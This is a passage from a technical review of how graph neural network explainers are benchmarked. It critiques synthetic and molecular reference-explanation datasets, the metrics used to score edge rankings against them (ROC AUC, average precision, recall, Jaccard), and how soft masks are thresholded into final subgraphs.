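The alternative is to choose a labelling rule that gives the network only one way to predict the label. The code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* contains three such tasks, called infection, community (a densely connected group of nodes) and saturation. Infection and community use four-layer networks by default. Saturation, which tests negative evidence, uses a single layer.

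In the infection task, some nodes of a random directed graph are infected, and each node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node. The original version of the task has five classes, for distances of 0, 1, 2, 3, and 4 or more. The node features record only whether a node is infected, so the network has to use the edges to work out the distance. The reference explanation is the path from the nearest infected node to the target node.

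This works best if there is only one such path. Longa and colleagues used a version with 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, and a probability of 0.004 for each possible edge. A healthy node then has an average of about 50 × 0.004 = 0.2 paths of length one from an infected node and 50 × 998 × 0.004² ≈ 0.8 paths of length two. That is about one path in total, so many nodes have several. Longa and colleagues compare the explanation with every valid path and keep the highest score. The more common solution, which the task's designers suggested, is to score only nodes with a unique shortest path, but this discards most of the data. In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024), it left 1,057 of 5,000 nodes for a two-layer network and 974 for a three-layer one.

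Even a unique path isn't quite the whole explanation, because to classify a node as two steps from the nearest infected node, a network also has to check that none of the node's direct neighbours is infected. A faithful explainer may therefore give some weight to healthy neighbours, and this counts as an error against the reference. Longa and colleagues merged distances one and two into a single class to simplify their results. This also reduces the problem, because one infected node within two steps is now enough to classify any healthy target. For nodes three or more steps from the nearest infected node, they use all incoming paths of length one or two as the reference, since the network has to rule out infection on all of them.

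A newer version makes the spread random, which weakens the reference. In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, 2% of the nodes start out infected, and at each step an infected node infects each neighbour with a fixed probability. The network predicts which nodes will be infected at the end, and the reference is the recorded chain of infection. But if two chains could have reached a node, chance decided which one did. The network's only inputs are the graph and the initial infections, which don't show which chain the simulation recorded.

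The saturation task concerns negative evidence, meaning parts of the input that count against the predicted class. Suppose a one-layer network scores a node by its number of red neighbours minus its number of blue neighbours, and predicts "red" if the score is positive. A node with three red, two blue and five white neighbours scores 1. Deleting the blue edges would raise the score to 3, but deleting the white edges would not change it.

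GNNExplainer can't show this difference because it gives blue and white edges alike low weights. Its best mask keeps the red edges, drops the blue ones because they lower the score, and drops the white ones because of the size penalty. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a linear one-layer network, the optimal subgraph contains exactly the neighbours that contribute positively. More generally, the best weight for an edge is 1 if increasing it always raises the score, and 0 if increasing it always lowers the score. This explains why Faber and colleagues found that GNNExplainer confuses negative evidence with irrelevant evidence. It also suggests fixing the problem by running GNNExplainer again for the other class, so that the blue edges get the high weights.

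A formula for the label doesn't always make the reference unique. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* includes two small tasks of this type. In "needle", the label depends on the value of one node out of eight, so there is only one place to look. In "hub", it depends on a score that combines a central node $i$ with its neighbours:

$$s_{hub} = 0.5\,x_i + 1.2\sum_{n \in \mathcal{N}_i} x_n$$

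The generator shifts the central node's value by 0.8 and each neighbour's by 2.0, upwards in one class and downwards in the other, and adds noise. The central node therefore contributes about 0.4 to the score and each neighbour about 2.4, all with the same sign. Unless the noise is large, a network can predict the label from any one neighbour. If it does, an explainer that finds only that neighbour would correctly identify what the network uses but miss most of the reference explanation.

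### ShapeGGen and large explanations

Small hand-built tasks cover few kinds of graph. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) introduced ShapeGGen, a generator in the GraphXAI software library that lets researchers vary a graph's size, motif, node features and how similar connected nodes are. Its basic dataset, SG-Base, starts with 1,200 separate house motifs. The generator adds nodes around each house, attaching them more often to well-connected nodes, until each piece has about 11 nodes. It then links the pieces, leaving out any link that would give a node more than two houses in its immediate neighbourhood. Each node is labelled by whether it has one or two houses in that neighbourhood, counting a house if at least one of its nodes is a neighbour.

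Agarwal and colleagues designed ShapeGGen to avoid three of the problems that Faber and colleagues had identified: redundant explanations, weak networks, and references that trivial methods can find. The construction doesn't guarantee that its references are unique and free of these problems, although Agarwal and colleagues say they are. The label depends on the number of houses one step away, but the reference includes all houses in the receptive field, which extends three steps. A house three steps away is therefore in the reference even though it doesn't affect the label. Four of the 11 node features also correlate with the label, so a network can partly predict the label without using the houses. *BetaExplainer* (2024) needed a different dataset because, it notes, ShapeGGen offers no data in which most node features are zero.

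This makes the published accuracy scores hard to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues kept the top 25% of nodes from each explanation and measured their overlap with the reference, as the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in either. On SG-Base, SubgraphX did best with 0.324, while random scores got 0.148 and GNNExplainer only 0.102. Low overlap could come from a poor explainer or a poor reference. But GNNExplainer was also close to random on unfaithfulness, which doesn't use the reference. Unfaithfulness compares the network's output on the original graph with its output on the explanation, and 0 means the two are identical. GNNExplainer scored 0.534, random explanations 0.579 and SubgraphX 0.254. The reference therefore isn't the only reason for GNNExplainer's poor result on this dataset.

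Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that explainers fail on graphs with large reference explanations, where "large" means a five-node house rather than a three-node triangle. They base this on unfaithfulness, which averaged 0.7476 across eight explainers for the houses and, they report, was about 60% lower for the triangles.

The difference is big, but motif size may not be the only cause. The triangle dataset also has slightly larger pieces and a weaker signal in its node features, and the networks had to be trained separately. The fixed 25% cut-off also matters. If a network needs an entire motif, the cut-off is more likely to remove part of a house than part of a triangle. A fairer test would vary only the motif and let the size of the explanation grow with it.

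### Controlling how far the network must look

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) introduces Synth-Dist, a dataset that controls difficulty more directly. Each graph has two identical five-node houses placed a chosen distance apart in a Barabási–Albert base, and its label depends on whether that distance is above or below a threshold. Since every graph contains two houses, a model cannot infer the label from the presence of a house or the number of nodes. The reference explanation consists of both houses and the shortest path between them.

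To solve the task, a network has to combine information from both houses, so the distance between them determines how many layers it needs. Di Mauro and colleagues found that GIN's average test accuracy rose from 0.62 with two layers to 1.00 with five. This is evidence that shallow shortcuts don't solve the task. BA-2Motifs would fail the same check because a one-layer network can solve it.

The reference is more convincing for houses that are close together than for those far apart. A network might predict "far" simply because no message from one house meets a message from the other, in which case the path between them isn't evidence for the prediction. The number of neighbours at the points where the houses attach may also hint at the distance, because well-connected nodes in the Barabási–Albert base tend to be close to everything, while its most distant pairs tend to be poorly connected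 nodes at the periphery. This might partly explain why two-layer networks reach 0.62 rather than the 0.50 expected by chance if the classes are equally common, though houses that are very close together would also help. Comparing these neighbour counts between the classes would show whether they do hint at the distance.

### Molecules

Chemistry seems to provide reference explanations that don't have to be planted in the graphs. Chemists have identified groups of atoms, called toxicophores, that tend to make a molecule mutagenic. Examples are the nitro (NO₂) and amino (NH₂) groups. Papers that explain GNNs trained on the MUTAG and Mutagenicity datasets therefore often treat these groups, usually attached to carbon rings, as the correct explanation for a mutagenic molecule.

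However, the link is only a correlation. The labels come from experiments and, as Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) point out in *B-XAIC Dataset*, may depend on subtler factors than known groups such as NO₂, so nobody can be sure the reference explanation is correct. The original MUTAG also comes from a 1991 study of nitro compounds, so NO₂ occurs in both classes and its presence alone can't explain why a network classifies one of these molecules as mutagenic and another as not.

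Agarwal and colleagues use the name MUTAG for a different dataset. They started with the 4,337 molecules that other papers call Mutagenicity and kept the 1,768 whose labels match the presence or absence of five toxicophores. The toxicophore rule is correct for every remaining molecule only because they discarded the 59% that didn't fit it. A network could still use a feature that merely accompanies a toxicophore.

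B-XAIC uses real molecules but computes their labels from explicit rules instead of taking them from experiments. Proszewska and colleagues took 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, and defined seven tasks. Three are to detect boron, phosphorus and halogens, respectively. Two are to detect larger structures: indole (a six-atom ring fused to a five-atom ring containing nitrogen) and any of the PAINS, a list of 480 patterns known to cause false positives in drug screening. The last two are to determine whether the molecule has more than four rings and whether any ring has more than six atoms.

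They then tested whether their GIN networks had learned these rules, a check few benchmarks include. In one experiment, they replaced the important atoms with carbon and scored the networks against the original labels. If a network depends on those atoms, its F1 score (a measure of classification quality out of 100) should fall sharply.

| Task | F1, original molecules | F1, atoms replaced by carbon |
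|---|---|---|
| Boron | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Phosphorus | 99.9 | 0.9 |
| Halogen | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Indole | 99.3 | 8.6 |
| PAINS | 94.0 | 39.6 |

The evidence for the three single-atom tasks is about as good as this kind of evidence gets. For PAINS, the networks still recognised many molecules without the atoms that were supposed to matter, so the reference is doubtful. The indole result is weaker than it looks because eight of indole's nine ring atoms are already carbon, so the substitution changes only the nitrogen. The networks evidently rely on that nitrogen, but the experiment can't show that they rely on the other eight atoms, which are also in the reference. A second experiment, which used random combinations of atoms, most of them chemically impossible, gives better evidence. The networks still recognised indole in at least 98% of cases without its usual surroundings.

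Proszewska and colleagues left the ring tasks out of the substitution test, and ring counting may have the same flaw as BA-2Motifs. In any connected molecule, the number of rings equals the number of bonds minus the number of atoms plus one. A molecule with more than four rings therefore has at least four more bonds than atoms, and a network that sums messages can work this out from neighbour counts without recognising any rings. GIN's scores are consistent with this. Its F1, averaged over the two classes, was 99.5 for counting rings but only 70.0 for finding large rings, where the formula does not help. If GIN uses the formula, the atoms in the rings are the wrong reference explanation for the counting task.

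B-XAIC also tests molecules that lack the pattern, which most benchmarks ignore. If a molecule has no boron, no atom should stand out, so Proszewska and colleagues check the explanation for outliers, which are scores far outside the range of the middle half. They call this a null explanation, and report the share of molecules that pass separately from how well the explainer ranks the pattern when it is present. For GIN, averaged over the tasks, SubgraphX passed 94% of the time and had a ranking score of 0.74 for atoms, where 0.5 is chance. GNNExplainer passed 68% of the time and scored 0.67. PGExplainer had the best ranking score for bonds (0.72) but passed the null test only 2% of the time, which means it nearly always highlights something in molecules without the pattern.

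An explainer could pass every null test by giving all atoms the same score, which is a good reason to report the two results separately. The null test also assumes that the network treats all atoms alike when the pattern is missing. A network may react more strongly to a nitrogen than to a carbon even in the boron task, and an explainer that accurately reflected this would fail. Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully guarantee that a network relies only on the intended structure. Even so, B-XAIC's single-atom tasks have the best-supported references of any dataset discussed here.

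### Checking a generator for shortcuts

Anyone who builds a new generator can find many of these problems before running an explainer. The easiest check is to compare simple statistics between the classes, including the number of nodes, the number of edges, the average degree and how often each node feature occurs. Matching only one of these isn't enough. Longa and colleagues matched the number of nodes in their Grid dataset, in which half the graphs have a 3-by-3 grid attached. Graphs without a grid have 15 to 30 nodes, and those with a grid have a base of 6 to 21 nodes plus the nine in the grid, which also gives 15 to 30.

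The number of edges still reveals the class. Without a grid, the graph is a tree, so a graph with $n$ nodes has $n - 1$ edges. A grid has 9 nodes and 12 edges, and one more edge connects it to the base, so the total is $(n - 9 - 1) + 12 + 1 = n + 3$. The average degree is always below 2 without a grid and above 2 with one, the same gap that Fontanesi and colleagues found in BA2grid.

The remedy is to give the other class a decoy with the same statistics. For the house, a suitable decoy has two nodes that are each joined to the same three others. Like the house, it has five nodes and six edges, with two nodes that have three neighbours and three that have two. If both shapes are attached to the base at a node with two neighbours, then neither the number of edges nor the list of degrees can separate the classes. A GNN can still tell the shapes apart. With the simplified rule that sums neighbours'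 numbers, every node in the decoy has the value 6 after two rounds, whereas the nodes of the house have 5, 6 or 7. (The whole house still might not be the right reference, because the network could look only for two three-neighbour nodes joined by an edge, which the house has and the decoy lacks.)

Isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement, are natural decoys. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) introduces a dataset named after them, built by attaching a benzene ring with two halogens to real molecular scaffolds. It also selects its benchmarks with RINGS, a framework meant to exclude datasets that a network can solve without using the graph's structure.

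Matching a few statistics by hand can miss combinations of them, so the next check is to train a simple classifier, such as a small decision tree, on all of the statistics. For node classification, the inputs would be the node's own degree and those of its neighbours. High accuracy is a problem if the statistic behind it depends on a different part of the graph from the one the reference marks, as the number of edges does in BA-2Motifs. A classifier that counts boron atoms also solves the boron task perfectly, but this is acceptable because the reference marks the same atom.

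The last check is to train several architectures and see which succeed. Longa and colleagues tried eight and set out to discard any with a training accuracy below 95%. On Grid, GraphSAGE and the graph attention network failed. Both average the messages from each node's neighbours, and all nodes in Grid start with identical features, so every node keeps the same representation however many layers there are. Both networks reached 99% test accuracy on House-Color, where the nodes have different colours. Their failure on Grid is partly a good sign, because it confirms that the node features carry no hidden information about the class.

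Networks that succeed may still have learned different rules, so each should be tested separately. The experimenter can repeat Wang and Shen's look-alike test, using the decoy as the look-alike. If a network still predicts "house" when given the decoy, the house is the wrong reference for that network, and explanations of its predictions shouldn't be scored against the house.

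## Scoring edge rankings against a reference explanation

Even if the reference explanation is right for the network under test, the experimenter still has to measure how well the explainer's edge scores match it. Several metrics do this, and papers have called at least four of them "accuracy". The same explanation can look almost perfect on one metric and worthless on another.

### Precision, recall and the two areas

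Suppose a receptive field has 206 edges, six of which form a house. An explainer gives its ten highest scores to edges outside the house, the next six to the house edges, and the lowest 190 to everything else. If the experimenter keeps the top six edges as the final subgraph, every edge falls into one of four groups:

- True positives are in both the final subgraph and the reference. Here there are none.
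- False positives are in the final subgraph but not in the reference. There are six.
- False negatives are in the reference but not in the final subgraph. There are six of these too.
- True negatives are in neither. There are 194.

Precision is the share of the returned edges that are right, and recall is the share of the right edges that the explainer returned:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

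Precision and recall are both 0 here. If the experimenter kept 16 edges instead, recall would be 1 and precision 6/16 = 0.375. When the final subgraph has as many edges as the reference, each wrong edge takes the place of a right one, so precision and recall are equal.

Two other metrics use the whole ranking, so they don't depend on a cut-off. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of non-motif edges above the cut-off, for every possible cut-off. The area under this curve, ROC AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge scores higher than a randomly chosen non-motif edge. The plausibility scores of Fontanesi and colleagues are the same quantity for nodes. In the example, each house edge outranks 190 of the 200 edges outside the house, so ROC AUC is 190/200 = 0.95, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

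The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Researchers usually calculate the area under it, PR AUC, as average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the motif edges. The house edges have ranks 11 to 16, so

$$AP = \frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{1}{11}+\frac{2}{12}+\frac{3}{13}+\frac{4}{14}+\frac{5}{15}+\frac{6}{16}\right) \approx 0.25$$

Joining the points of the curve with straight lines would give 0.22 instead. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, explain that straight lines are correct for ROC curves but not for precision-recall curves.

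The same ranking therefore has a ROC AUC of 0.95, an average precision of 0.25 and a top-six recall of 0. ROC AUC is high because the ten wrong edges at the top are only 5% of the 200 edges outside the house, which keeps the false positive rate low, but those ten are most of what a user would see. If the top 16 edges stay the same but there are only 20 edges outside the house, ROC AUC falls to 0.50. With 1,100, as in an average receptive field in BA-Shapes, it rises to 0.99. Average precision remains 0.25 because it doesn't depend on any edge ranked below the last house edge.

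ROC AUC can also rank a less useful explanation above a more useful one. Suppose a hard-mask explainer returns only three of the six house edges. All other edges tie at zero. ROC AUC counts a tie as half, so the explainer scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, well below the 0.95 of the explainer whose top ten edges are all wrong. Average precision reverses the order, giving the hard mask 0.51 and the other explainer 0.25.

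### What papers mean by "accuracy"

The original papers bear out what Himmelhuber and colleagues say about the word "accuracy", though some details differ from their summary.

Ying and colleagues define "explanation accuracy" by treating explanation as edge classification. Each edge's label is whether it belongs to the motif, and its prediction score is the importance weight the explainer gives it. They don't name a curve, but Luo and colleagues, who follow the same settings, call the metric AUC, which normally means the area under the ROC curve. The "accuracy gains" that Luo and colleagues report for PGExplainer are therefore improvements in ranking edges, and don't show how many edges in a final subgraph are correct.

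For ZORRO, Himmelhuber and colleagues describe accuracy as the rate at which important edges match those in the reference, citing a 2020 version of the paper. In the 2021 version, Funke and colleagues score nodes instead of edges. Their figures fit the ordinary definition of accuracy, the share of all nodes that the explainer puts on the correct side:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}$$

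Funke and colleagues also scored an empty explanation, which got an accuracy of 0.84 because about 84% of the nodes are outside the motif. GNNExplainer got 0.81, lower than marking nothing, although 40% of the nodes it marked were in the motif. They warn against using accuracy alone and also report precision, which is 0 for the empty explanation.

Precision has the opposite weakness, because an explainer can raise it by returning a very small explanation. ZORRO had the highest precision, 0.95, but this and its accuracy of 0.90 imply that it found only about 40% of the motif's nodes. An explainer can also achieve high precision on an untrained network. A simple gradient method reached 0.94 on a GCN with random weights, and 0.87 after training.

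The accuracy of 0.21 that Funke and colleagues report for PGExplainer looks wrong. They write that they let soft-mask methods mark exactly as many nodes as the motif has. Even if every marked node were wrong, accuracy would be about 1 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.68. PGExplainer must have marked most of the nodes, perhaps because many of its scores were tied.

Lucic and colleagues use a third definition for CF-GNNExplainer. They define accuracy as the proportion of explanations that delete only edges inside the motifs, and calculate it only for nodes that the GNN places in a motif. By this definition, an explanation that deletes a single edge of a house motif counts as correct, although its recall is only 1/6.

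Judging by their published numbers, they seem to have calculated something more lenient. On BA-Shapes, a random baseline deleted 503 edges on average and still had an accuracy of 0.17. It is hard to see how 17% of such random deletions could consist entirely of house edges. The number looks more like precision, the average share of deleted edges that lie in houses. If so, CF-GNNExplainer's accuracy of 0.96 on BA-Shapes means that 96% of its deletions were in houses, not that 96% of its explanations were free of errors.

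The explainer in the 206-edge example would have an accuracy of 0.95 as Luo and colleagues use the word. By the ordinary definition, its top six edges would have an accuracy of 194/206 = 0.94, lower than the 0.97 for an empty explanation. By Lucic and colleagues' written definition, its accuracy would be 0 if the top six edges were treated as the deleted edges.

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* avoids some of this confusion by listing accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) side by side. On its three datasets, CF-GNNExplainer had accuracies of 90% to 97% but recalls of only 39% to 54%. It also had higher precision and lower recall than GNNExplainer, as one would expect from a method that seeks as few edges as possible.

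*BAGEL* calls agreement with human reasons "plausibility", because the model may not have used the reference explanation at all. It measures plausibility by F1 for hard masks and PR AUC for soft masks.

### GNNExplainer's scores by node class

Himmelhuber and colleagues propose replacing ROC AUC with PR AUC and adding recall for the final subgraph. They argue that the many true negatives make ROC AUC too optimistic, and that a metric with a cut-off is needed because users see only the final subgraph and hard-mask methods produce nothing else. Their averages and standard deviations for GNNExplainer, with six edges in the final subgraph, are:

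| Node class | ROC AUC | PR AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.98 ± 0.07 | 0.69 ± 0.19 | 0.65 ± 0.18 |
| Shoulder | 0.98 ± 0.91 | 0.51 ± 0.19 | 0.51 ± 0.13 |
| Bottom | 0.93 ± 0.18 | 0.56 ± 0.22 | 0.57 ± 0.21 |
| Cycle | 0.71 ± 0.22 | 0.55 ± 0.16 | 0.52 ± 0.14 |

The first three rows are from BA-Shapes and the last is from Tree-Cycles. For shoulder nodes, ROC AUC is almost perfect, yet about half of the six edges in the final subgraph are wrong. (Half the house may, however, be all that the network needs for these nodes.)

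A single ranking can produce numbers like those for top nodes. Suppose that, out of 1,106 edges, an explainer ranks four house edges first, then 66 wrong edges, then the last two house edges. Its ROC AUC is 0.98, its average precision 0.69 and its top-six recall 0.67. The final six-edge subgraph would contain four right edges and two wrong ones. That isn't a bad explanation, but it misses a third of the house's edges, which a reader couldn't tell from the ROC AUC alone.

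The standard deviation of 0.91 for shoulder nodes must be a misprint. Scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.98 can have a standard deviation of at most √(0.98 × 0.02) = 0.14, which occurs when 98% of the scores are 1 and the rest are 0. The correct value may be 0.09.

The text also mistakenly defines false negatives as edges in the final subgraph but not in the reference, which are false positives. With that definition, the formula for recall would give precision. The error doesn't affect the table, since precision and recall are equal when both the subgraph and the reference have six edges. The paper seems to have calculated recall correctly, because it reports values of 0.75 or higher for subgraphs of 20 edges, where precision could be at most 6/20 = 0.30.

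The slip matters for the argument because Himmelhuber and colleagues recommend recall to account for an explanation's compactness. Recall can't do that, since an explainer that returns the entire receptive field has a recall of 1. Precision falls when an explainer returns unnecessary edges, so a paper that doesn't fix the size of the subgraph needs to report both precision and recall.

### The case for ROC AUC

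GNNExplainer had nearly the same PR AUC on bottom nodes in BA-Shapes (0.56) as on cycle nodes in Tree-Cycles (0.55), but random guessing scores much higher on cycle nodes. Saito and Rehmsmeier give the PR AUC of a random classifier as the share of positives, which for an average receptive field is 6/1,106, or about 0.005, in BA-Shapes and 6/19, or 0.32, in Tree-Cycles. With so few positives, the expected average precision of a random order is somewhat higher, at about 0.01 and 0.41. GNNExplainer was therefore far better than chance on bottom nodes and only modestly better on cycle nodes. ROC AUC shows this difference directly (0.93 against 0.71), because guessing gives 0.5 on both datasets.

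Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues tested this with simulated classifiers in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024). They drew scores for positives and negatives from fixed distributions and varied only the ratio between the two groups, from 1:1 to 1:99. Over 1,000 simulations for each setting, ROC AUC stayed the same while PR AUC changed drastically. Subtracting the random baseline from PR AUC, or dividing by it, didn't remove the dependence on the ratio, because the effect also depends on how good the classifier is.

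This seems to contradict the earlier calculation, in which ROC AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.99 as the receptive field grew. The difference is in what stays fixed. There, the explainer always ranked ten wrong edges above the house. Richardson and colleagues in effect keep the share of wrong edges constant. With a constant share of 5%, the house example looks like this:

| Edges outside the house | Wrong edges ranked above it | ROC AUC | Average precision | Average precision of a random order |
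|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1,100 | 55 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

If an explainer's mistakes are mostly edges near the explained node, a larger receptive field adds easy edges and raises ROC AUC without improving the explanation. If it makes mistakes at the same rate everywhere, a larger receptive field lowers average precision even though the explainer is as good as before. A paper could help readers tell which case is closer to the truth by also reporting the size of the receptive field and how many wrong edges rank above a typical motif edge.

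McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common claim that PR AUC is generally better when positives are rare. They show how the two metrics are related. For a list of edges, the relation becomes

$$\text{ROC AUC} = 1 - \operatorname{mean}_e\,\text{FPR}_e, \qquad AP = 1 - \frac{N}{N+P}\,\operatorname{mean}_e\frac{\text{FPR}_e}{s_e}$$

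where the means run over the $P$ motif edges, $N$ is the number of other edges, $\text{FPR}_e$ is the share of those that rank above motif edge $e$, and $s_e$ is the share of all edges ranked at or above $e$. Near the top of the ranking $s_e$ is small, so a mistake there costs more average precision. ROC AUC weights all mistakes equally.

In the 206-edge example, moving one house edge from rank 11 to rank 1 raises ROC AUC by 0.008 and average precision from 0.25 to 0.40. If a house edge were last in the ranking, moving it up past ten wrong edges would also raise ROC AUC by 0.008, but average precision would rise by less than 0.001.

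McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on how people will use the scores, rather than on how rare the positives are. For explainers this still favours average precision, because users look only at the top few edges. The metric that Himmelhuber and colleagues recommend is therefore suitable, but their argument from class imbalance, for which they cite Saito and Rehmsmeier, is doubtful.

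For people who care mainly about the top of the ranking, Richardson and colleagues calculate ROC AUC only up to a false positive rate of 0.1 and rescale it so that a random ranking still scores 0.5. The 206-edge example then scores 0.74 instead of 0.95. But that limit allows 20 false positives in this example, 110 in an average BA-Shapes receptive field and only about one in Tree-Cycles, so a limit that suits one dataset may be useless on another.

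The choice may matter less for ranking explainers on one dataset. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, scored six explainers, including their own ProxyExplainer, by both metrics on two datasets. These are four of the six:

| Explainer | MUTAG, ROC AUC | MUTAG, average precision | BA-2Motifs, ROC AUC | BA-2Motifs, average precision |
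|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.682 | 0.232 | 0.644 | 0.608 |
| GradCAM | 0.727 | 0.247 | 0.714 | 0.664 |
| PGExplainer | 0.832 | 0.611 | 0.734 | 0.682 |
| ProxyExplainer | 0.977 | 0.756 | 0.935 | 0.839 |

ROC AUC and average precision rank all six explainers in the same order on each dataset, but the gaps between explainers differ. On MUTAG, PGExplainer is about 0.1 ahead of GradCAM by ROC AUC and more than 0.36 ahead by average precision. Comparisons between datasets also depend on the metric. GNNExplainer has a slightly higher ROC AUC on MUTAG than on BA-2Motifs, but its average precision is less than half as high on MUTAG. High average precision is easier to reach on BA-2Motifs because the motif makes up a fifth or more of the edges.

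A paper should calculate the area under the curve separately for each explanation, whichever curve it uses, and then average the results. Suppose one explanation scores motif edges 0.9 and all others 0.6, and a second scores motif edges 0.5 and all others 0.1. Both rankings are perfect, with an ROC AUC of 1. If the two graphs are the same size, pooling their edges lowers the ROC AUC to 0.75, because the second graph's motif edges score lower than the first graph's other edges.

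### What papers reported in 2025 and 2026

ROC AUC is still common, and B-XAIC also used a ranking score in 2025. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports ROC AUC as a measure of "accuracy (a.k.a plausibility)", along with the GNN's prediction accuracy, explanation size and a measure of faithfulness. It proposes a correction to the edge scores of GNNs that select an explanatory subgraph as part of making a prediction. On BA-2Motifs, the four networks already had ROC AUCs of 98.6% to 99.3%, which left little room for improvement, and the correction raised each by less than 0.2 percentage points. On Benzene, where scores started lower, it raised them by up to 3.9 points.

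*Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) calculates ROC AUC for nodes separately in each graph. GNNExplainer scored 0.94 on one synthetic dataset and 0.72 on another, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.88 and 0.22. A random ranking averages 0.5 on any dataset, so the 0.22 shows that Integrated Gradients ranked the second dataset's nodes largely in the wrong order.

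Other recent papers measure overlap at a fixed size. *B-cos GNNs* takes as many top-scoring nodes as the reference has and scores them with the Jaccard index (intersection over union), which Agarwal and colleagues also used. The paper uses ROC AUC only as a secondary metric because a high value doesn't require the top nodes to match the motif. At this fixed size, the Jaccard index and recall always rank explanations of the same graph identically, although the Jaccard index is lower for partial matches. For example, finding three of six nodes gives a Jaccard index of 3/9 = 0.33 and a recall of 0.5.

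*TopoSHAP* also uses the Jaccard index (intersection over union), which it calls "explanation accuracy". If a molecule has several acceptable references, *TopoSHAP* uses the score for the best match. To compare edge-based explainers, it scores each node by summing the mask weights on its edges. This can favour well-connected nodes, because four edges with a weight of 0.3 add up to more than one edge with a weight of 1. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026), which proposes a common set of metrics, also defines "accuracy" as the Jaccard index, so the word still had at least two meanings in 2026.

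*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* reports how often the highest-scoring node is in the reference, the corresponding hit rate for the top five, and the share of total relevance on reference nodes. These measures suit a biologist who can follow up only a few genes.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), from a neighbouring field, provides the clearest recent evidence for reporting more than ROC AUC. It tries to predict which edges belong to a circuit, the part of a neural network responsible for a particular behaviour. The median reference circuit contains 5.7% of the edges, similar to the 2.9% in the 206-edge example. The paper's method had a high ROC AUC, but when it was limited to the number of edges in the reference circuit, its median precision was 0.534, lower than that of three existing methods. Setting this limit, like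 fixing the size in *B-cos GNNs* and *TopoSHAP*, requires knowing how large the right answer is.

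## Cutting edge scores down to a final subgraph

Ranking metrics use every edge score, but the user usually sees a drawing of only a few edges. To produce it, the experimenter has to choose where to cut off the ranking. This choice can change the class that the network predicts for the subgraph. On synthetic data, experimenters often base the cutoff on the size of the ground-truth explanation.

### From fractional weights to whole edges

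GNNExplainer tunes its mask by running the GNN on a graph whose edges have weights between 0 and 1. In the final subgraph, each edge is either kept or removed. These are different inputs, so the GNN can predict the original class for the weighted graph and another class for the final subgraph.

Suppose a network adds up the weights of all the edges in the receptive field and predicts "house" if the total is above 6.5. The explainer scores the six house edges at 0.9 and the 20 other edges at 0.1. The total is 6 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.1 = 7.4, so the soft mask preserves the prediction. If the experimenter keeps only the six best edges, at full weight, the total falls to 6 and the label flips, even though the final subgraph is exactly the house. The 20 discarded edges had together added 2 to the total. In an average BA-Shapes receptive field, 1,100 edges with a weight of 0.05 would add 55.

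Real GNNs do more than add up edge weights, but they are sensitive to fractional ones. In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues trained a GCN on ordinary BA-2Motifs graphs, then varied the weights of the motif edges and the base edges separately. Accuracy stayed high only when both were close to 1. In one example, the network misclassified a graph with motif edges at 0.9 and base edges at 0.3, roughly the weights a good soft mask assigns. Accuracy also fell when only the explanation edges remained. The network can therefore be unreliable both on the soft mask during optimisation and on the final subgraph.

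Chen and colleagues train a second network, a surrogate, on a mixture of ordinary and weighted graphs and explain that one instead. This raised ROC AUC in 23 of 25 combinations of explainer and dataset. For PGExplainer on BA-2Motifs, it rose from 0.672 to 0.758, though with standard deviations of 0.326 and 0.232 over ten runs. The user wants to explain the original network, however, and Chen and colleagues prove that the two networks share an explanation if both are nearly as accurate as possible and every input has a single well-defined explanation. The second condition fails, for example, when either the triangle or the square of a house motif is enough for the prediction. The final subgraph therefore still needs to be checked on the original GNN.

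Penalties that push scores towards 0 or 1 narrow the gap between the soft mask and the final subgraph, but *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) notes that they aren't guaranteed to close it.

### Cutting by score, number or share

An experimenter can keep all edges above a fixed score, a fixed number of edges, or a fixed share of them. These rules differ greatly.

With a fixed cutoff, the size of the explanation depends on the scale of the scores. If the cutoff is 0.5 and an explainer gives house edges 0.9 and all others 0.1, the final subgraph is the house. If it gives them 0.45 and 0.05, the ranking is just as good but the final subgraph is empty. If it gives every edge 0.6, the final subgraph is the whole receptive field. Longa and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by rescaling each mask's scores to run from 0 to 1. They first discard masks whose highest and lowest scores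 differ by less than 0.001, since rescaling these would turn tiny differences into large ones. The discarded cases are also left out of the average, so an explainer isn't penalized for failing on them.

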